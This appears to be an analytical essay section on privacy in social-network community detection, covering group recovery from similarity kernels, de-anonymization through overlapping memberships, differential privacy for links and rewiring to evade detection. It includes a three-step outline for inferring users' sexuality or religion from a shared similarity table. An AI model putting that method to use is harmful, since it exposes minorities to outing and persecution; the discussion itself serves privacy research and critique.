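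Outsiders may find the new system harder to check. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it might seem. Earlier versions showed some of the platform's political measurements, but a trained model now controls the selection. Under SimClusters, X could have shown Maria which communities it had connected her to, and she could have objected to one of them. If she asked the same about the new feed, X could give her a long list of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that the European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of the switch to the new system.

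## Tests of whether overlapping memberships, noise and rewiring protect people

A similarity kernel does not assign anyone to a group, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that their approach avoids the privacy and stereotyping problems of dividing a network into communities. An analyst can test that conclusion by trying to recover the groups from the kernel.

### Getting the groups back from a similarity table

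This is easy on the earlier network of six users in two triangles. Suppose the embedding gives each user a single number. Laplacian Eigenmaps keeps the numbers of linked users close together, and in its simplest form it gives the members of one triangle 1, 1 and 0.56, and the members of the other −0.56, −1 and −1. The kernel compares users by cosine, which for single numbers is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. After rescaling, every pair inside a triangle scores 1 and every other pair scores 0. A partition into the two triangles would produce the same table of scores.

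Larger networks need more numbers per user, called dimensions, and the table then contains values between 0 and 1, but the groups can still be easy to see. In Liu and colleagues' demonstration with synthetic groups of 100, the table reproduced the groups when the embedding had a suitable number of dimensions. With sixteen groups, eight dimensions were enough to recover most of the structure. Liu and colleagues also cite proofs that applying ordinary clustering to this kind of embedding can recover the groups of a stochastic block model without error, under conditions that match the theoretical limit for any method.

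Someone who obtained the table for a real platform could proceed as follows:

1. Divide each column by the entry that compares that user with themselves. This entry is always 1 before the method scales the columns, so the division undoes the scaling.
2. Run a standard clustering program on the result, which returns numbered clusters.
3. Look up users who are open about their religion or sexuality, and see which clusters contain most of them.

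The attacker could skip the clustering, because Liu and colleagues' formula for averaging outcomes, Ky/K1, works on any list of numbers. If the attacker enters 1 for every openly lesbian user and 0 for everyone else, the formula returns the weighted share of openly lesbian users around each person. In the earlier example of four users in two pairs, suppose only the first user is openly lesbian. The averages are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the second user, who has disclosed nothing, scores four times as high as the third and fourth. Where people tend to befriend others of the same sexuality, the calculation that measures fairness also ranks people by how likely they are to belong to the minority.

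An outsider who sees only the final inequality figure can't do any of this. An employee who already has the list of links gains little from the table, because she could run Louvain on the links instead. The table is most useful to someone who receives it without the links, such as an outside auditor or a thief. A platform could reduce the risk by never sharing the table and deleting it after each audit. If the links carry almost no information about an attribute, as with gender on Deezer, a table computed from them will carry almost none either.

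The kernel keeps labels out of people's files and doesn't force a bisexual man into a category for gay or straight men. This is a real improvement if the complaint is that an outsider presumed to decide what someone is. But the information an outsider would need to decide is still there, so the claim that the method avoids the privacy problem is too strong.

### Why several memberships make a person easier to find

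Overlapping groups describe people more accurately than a partition does, but they can also make people easier to identify. Suppose Maria's workplace has 300 people and her choir has 50, and only Maria and one colleague belong to both. An anonymous record that places someone in the choir leaves 50 candidates. If the record also places that person in the workplace, only two remain. The attack on Xing also relied on the fact that few people share the same combination of groups.

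Degrees of membership narrow the search further. With three communities, a partition allows three descriptions of a person. Letting people belong to any combination of the three allows seven, and splitting each person's membership among them in tenths allows 66. X's SimClusters system had about 145,000 communities, which can form more than 10 billion pairs. Many users would share the most popular pairs, but someone with two or three unusual interests could easily be the only one with that combination.

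This puts privacy and dignity in conflict. People who object to crude categories want descriptions detailed enough to be fair to the individual, but a description that fits only Maria identifies her.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect in *De-anonymizing Social Networks with Overlapping Community Structure*. In their model, the chance that two people are linked depends on how many communities they share:

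p = 1 / (1 + a e⁻ˣ),

where x is the number of shared communities and a controls how sparse the network is. With a = 5, the chance is 17% for two people who share no community, 35% for one shared community, 60% for two and 80% for three.

The attacker has an anonymous network and a named one, but no seed accounts. The program searches for the assignment of names to accounts that makes the links in the two networks agree as closely as possible, with a large penalty for matching an account to a person with different community memberships. In effect, it will match Maria only to an account that belongs to the same workplace, the same choir and no other community.

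The most realistic test used four co-authorship networks, each from a different area of computer science. All four contained the same 3,176 people, who belonged to 89 communities. The program compared the networks two at a time and correctly re-identified about 90% of the people. A genetic algorithm, which improves a random assignment by trial and error, averaged about 60%.

The number of communities helps explain this result. If each scientist belonged to one of 89 equal communities, an attacker who knew the community would still have about 36 candidates. But 89 communities can form 3,916 pairs, which is more than the number of scientists. In practice, memberships are not spread so evenly, and some scientists would share a combination, but the program can then use their links to tell them apart.

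The program re-identified more people when the data included more communities relative to the number of users. In samples of 500 to 2,000 LiveJournal users, it did much worse with one community for every 40 users than with one for every 13. With at least one for every ten, it re-identified roughly 80% or more of users.

The researchers also report that overlap raised the re-identification rate by about 70%, apparently meaning percentage points. On synthetic networks, their program re-identified around 20% of users when communities did not overlap and around 90% when many did. But the program was designed for overlap and does badly without it. The genetic algorithm re-identified 40% to 60% of users on average whether or not communities overlapped. An attacker can choose the best program for each network, so the extra danger from overlap is closer to 30 to 50 points than to 70. In *Social Network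 De-anonymization with Overlapping Communities*, the conference version of the work, Wu, Hu and colleagues say that other algorithms might do better than theirs. They also left out attacks that start from seed accounts.

A more serious weakness is that the attacker in these tests knows everyone's memberships, which are identical in the two networks. If Maria is the only person with her combination, the attacker can find her from the memberships alone. A real attacker would usually have to detect communities in each network separately. Errors in either one could give Maria different memberships in the two networks, and the penalty would then push the program away from the correct match.

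As in Fu and colleagues' earlier work, both networks contain the same people. The program's running time grows with the sixth power of the number of users, so a network with ten times as many users takes about a million times as long. Nobody could run it unchanged on a platform with millions of users. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating overlap as a privacy protection. A platform that published detailed memberships next to anonymous records would give an attacker the information that the tests assume the attacker has.

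### What changes when people can see their communities

Most platforms that sort people into communities don't tell them, but the one proposed in *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) would. It would describe society as a large set of overlapping communities, some that people join openly and others that an algorithm finds from shared attitudes. Posts would carry labels naming the communities in which they are widely accepted or divisive. The platform would favour posts that people agree on across a community's internal divisions, and communities could pay to make those posts more prominent.

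Weyl and colleagues want to correct a false impression that current feeds create. A user who sees a post everywhere may conclude that most people agree with it, when it is popular only in the few communities the platform has placed her in. For entertainment platforms such as TikTok, they suggest starting by showing users a list of the communities the platform identifies them with. They would count it as a success if users began to edit the list.

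This would answer part of the complaint about covert inference. A man who sees himself listed in a church he left ten years ago could remove himself. How much this helps depends on how many people check the list, and Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that only a small minority use the more demanding controls on current platforms. A person who never opens the list would keep whatever memberships the algorithm assigned.

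The list and the labels on posts can also expose someone to anyone who glances at their screen. If Maria's feed is full of posts marked as popular among lesbian writers, anyone who sees it can guess why she is getting them, even if the posts are about gardening.

The proposal mostly assumes that the data it needs are public, as they are on many news platforms. Weyl and colleagues say that making such data public would be completely unacceptable on most workplace and entertainment platforms, and they sketch some protections. The platform could do the clustering itself and give others only totals. A community could see how its members reacted to posts within it, but not what they did elsewhere. Members could also hide parts of their identity from communities where revealing them would be inappropriate.

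Limiting what each community sees suits people who come out in stages. Maria could be open in the choir while her colleagues see only what she does in the workplace community. The company running the platform would still see both, so this protects her only from other users.

Weyl and colleagues expect that hiding some affiliations would not greatly distort the platform's measurements unless it affected the divisions between groups. When persecuted minorities hide their affiliations, it probably would affect those divisions. For example, gay men in a conservative religious community have a strong reason to hide that they are gay, and they are also among the people who could show where that community and a gay community agree. If they are missing from the data, the two communities will look further apart than they are.

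The proposal suggests a business model in which news platforms approach the representatives of easily identified communities, such as organised religions, and negotiate payment for promoting content to their members. Users would get discounts or extra services for opting in. If the platform identifies members from their friendships, a woman who has left a strict church could receive an offer to see more of its messages. Even if she refused, she would learn from the offer that the platform still counts her as a member.

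Weyl and colleagues call their design "speculative and untested", and one of the open questions they list is whether communities can be detected accurately at scale with adequate privacy. Publishing only totals would not settle that question. Suppose a label shows that 12 members of a small community approved of a post on Monday and 13 on Tuesday. If Maria was the only person to join in between, anyone who knows that can tell she approved. Protecting her requires some uncertainty about the count.

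### Hiding links with random noise

Differential privacy provides that uncertainty in a measurable way. An organisation adds random noise to its data or results, and a number called epsilon (ε) limits how much anyone can learn from them about a particular item. For links, the definition compares two possible networks, A and B, that differ in just one link. A method satisfies it if, for every possible result,

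P(result from A) ≤ e^ε × P(result from B).

If ε is zero, the two networks give every result with the same probability, so the result reveals nothing about the link. A larger ε means less noise and weaker protection.

The definition for whole users is much stricter. It uses the same inequality, but A and B can differ in all the links of one user. It therefore limits what anyone can learn from the result about all of Maria's friendships together, whereas the definition for links limits what they can learn about each one separately.

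Chakraborty, Chatterjee and Nandy (2024), in *PriME*, studied overlapping memberships using the definition of differential privacy for links. For each pair of users, there is a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) that a program correctly reports whether they are linked. Otherwise, it reports the opposite. They used the local version of differential privacy, in which this happens before the analyst receives the data, so users don't have to trust the analyst with the true network.

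With ε = 4, the program flips 1.8% of its answers. Most pairs in a social network have no link, so most of these flips create false links. The 1,222 American political blogs form 746,031 pairs, of which fewer than 20,000 are linked, so the program would add about 13,000 false links and remove only around 300 real ones. Roughly four in ten links in the noisy network would be false, so a blogger could plausibly deny any one of them.

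The analyst knows how often answers are flipped, so PriME can correct for the flips on average by subtracting the expected number of false links and rescaling what remains. It then uses the leading eigenvectors of the corrected table to place each user among several corners, each representing someone who belongs entirely to one community. A user halfway between two corners belongs equally to both communities.

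Chakraborty and colleagues ran this on the political blogs and sorted the results into five grades, from highly conservative to highly liberal. The noise changed the membership of only 17 of the 1,222 blogs. In a Facebook network of 1,234 people and four communities, it moved on average about 6% of a person's membership from one community to another.

These results are useful to an analyst but bad for a blogger who wants to hide his politics. Chakraborty and colleagues say that local differential privacy protects people's identities and affiliations in social networks, but their experiment shows that the version for links can leave affiliations almost as easy to infer as before. A blogger with 30 links to conservative blogs can deny any one of them, but he can't convincingly deny the pattern, because that would require many independent errors that all happened to favor conservative blogs.

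Smaller values of ε give more protection but also do more damage. In PriME's theory, noise multiplies the bound on the estimation error by

(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This factor is 1.04 at ε = 4, 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on how many links users have, no method with the same guarantee can do much better. At ε = 1, the program would add nearly 200,000 false links to the blog network, or about ten for every real one.

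Chakraborty and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future research. Flipping more answers could provide it, but the reported network would no longer be useful. Each blog has 1,221 possible links. To keep the total for all of them at ε = 4, the program would have to flip 49.9% of its answers, and at 50% the reported network would contain no information.

Other methods could waste less of the data, but none can produce an accurate list of memberships under a strict guarantee for whole users. If Maria's entry hardly depends on her links, an analyst can't learn much about her from it. The guarantee is better suited to figures about everyone, such as inequality on a platform. An auditor could add noise to the final figure from Liu and colleagues' measure and publish it without revealing much about any one user.

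Even differential privacy would not stop an observer from combining general findings with other knowledge. If a study showed that most members of lesbian choirs are lesbians, someone who knew that Maria sang in one could infer that she is probably a lesbian, whether or not the study included her. Differential privacy limits what people can learn from Maria's data, but this inference doesn't depend on her data.

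Whoever collects or publishes the data has to add the noise, so users don't need to do anything or give up any friends. But the local version is a poor fit for a platform that hosts the friendships, because the platform needs the true links to show people their friends' posts. It makes more sense for researchers who ask people about their contacts, or for a platform that gives a network to outsiders.

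Noise makes individual links unreliable, which would make the data useless for suggesting friends or tracing how a rumour spread. The loss of accuracy is also greatest for people with few links. PriME ignores the links of users who have too few to analyse and assigns them equal membership in every community. This hides them well, but the result contains no information about their actual memberships.

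Adding noise to links doesn't resolve the complaint about dignity either, because the analyst still gets a list of how strongly each person belongs to each community, and someone can still name the communities. Publishing only noisy totals would come closer, since nobody outside the organisation would receive a description of any individual, although the organisation could still make one.

### Changing a few friendships to escape a community

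In rewiring, people who want to hide change their own links. Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei (2024), in *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search*, imagine a tool that tells users which accounts to unfollow so that an algorithm no longer places them in a certain community. The tool is meant for people such as members of political or religious organisations, who might want to avoid detection without leaving the platform.

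In the six-user network, suppose one of the two users on the bridge between the triangles wants to leave her own triangle's community. If she drops one of her two friends there and adds one new friend in the other triangle, the division with the highest modularity still puts her in her old community. She moves if she drops both friends, or if she drops one and befriends both of the people in the other triangle she isn't yet linked to. Dropping both friends takes the fewest changes, two, but she loses every friend she had in the group.

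A real network has far too many possible combinations of link changes to try them all. Bernini and colleagues instead trained a program by reinforcement learning, in which it tries changes and receives a reward for good outcomes. The user can make at most a fixed number of changes, either removing links to people inside her community or adding links to people outside it. The goal is to move her out of that community while changing the rest of the network and its communities as little as possible.

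The program counts as successful if the user's new community is different enough from her old one. Suppose Maria had 40 others in her old community and has 60 in the new one, including 10 from before. One common measure of similarity doubles the number of people in both and divides by the two sizes added together:

2 × 10 / (40 + 60) = 0.2.

If the threshold is 0.3, Maria counts as hidden, but an observer could still draw the same conclusion if the 10 people who came with her are the openly lesbian members of her choir. A stricter goal, separating the user from particular people, would fit her problem better. Bernini and colleagues mention this goal but leave it for later work.

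On five real networks, the method balanced hiding users and limiting changes better than the older methods tested. It also remained effective against a community detection algorithm not used in training. This matters because users rarely know which algorithm a platform or an outsider will use.

Silvestri, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Community Membership Hiding via Gradient-based Optimization*, replaced the trained program with a more direct search. Their method gives each of the user's possible links a score between −1 and 1 and adjusts the scores step by step. It adds or keeps links that score at least 0.5, and removes or leaves out those that score −0.5 or lower. It favours cutting ties to prominent members of the user's community and making ties to prominent people elsewhere. After each change to the network, it runs community detection again and stops as soon as the user is hidden,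 whereas the earlier method used its whole budget without checking.

Silvestri and colleagues found that their method hid users more often, needed less computing and used the budget more efficiently than Bernini and colleagues' method. They note that such a search could in principle cut a user off from everyone, although this didn't happen in their experiments.

Both methods assume that whoever runs them knows the whole network and can run the community detection algorithm on it, though Bernini and colleagues think theirs might work with partial knowledge. An ordinary user has neither the network nor the algorithm, so she would probably depend on the platform for advice. The methods could then protect her from advertisers or outsiders who analyse the network, but they would do little to protect her from the platform, which would know what she was trying to hide and which friends she had dropped.

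She also doesn't control all of her links. On a platform where friendship is mutual, a stranger has to accept her request. Where people can follow one another without asking, she can stop following the other women in the choir, but they may go on following her. Bernini and colleagues' method changes only links the user creates, so an analyst who also checks her followers may still see the connection.

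Escaping a partition doesn't protect Maria from other methods. Both teams tested only partitions, not overlapping communities. A method that allows several memberships might place her mainly in her new contacts' community but still record a smaller share in the choir. An attacker who counts the openly lesbian women among her remaining friends would not need to detect communities. Comparing the network with an older copy could expose people leaving a congregation, and it might also draw attention to people who were trying to hide.

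Changing Maria's links can also affect other users, because the algorithm may then divide the network differently and move them to other communities. Someone who changed nothing could end up in a community that an observer labels as a religious minority. Bernini and colleagues' method tries to keep such side effects small but doesn't rule them out. Members of a group could also coordinate their changes to hide the whole group, which researchers call community deception. This could protect a persecuted congregation, but Bernini and colleagues point out that criminals could use the same technique to avoid detection.

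The platform's data remain almost as useful as before, because only a few links change. Maria bears most of the burden, because she has to stop following friends, and perhaps follow strangers whose posts don't interest her, to make a program's inferences about her life less accurate.

Rewiring gives people some control over what others can infer about them, which is part of what they want when they object on grounds of dignity. But it doesn't stop others from categorising people, and it makes them responsible for avoiding it. A gay man who has to unfriend his gay friends online to avoid a label may find that more humiliating than the label.

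A platform could spare him this by letting users opt out, then either excluding them from its own community detection or changing their links only in the copies of the network it gives to others. He would keep his friends and still be harder to place in a group using those copies. Neither measure would protect him from someone who collected the original links from public pages.
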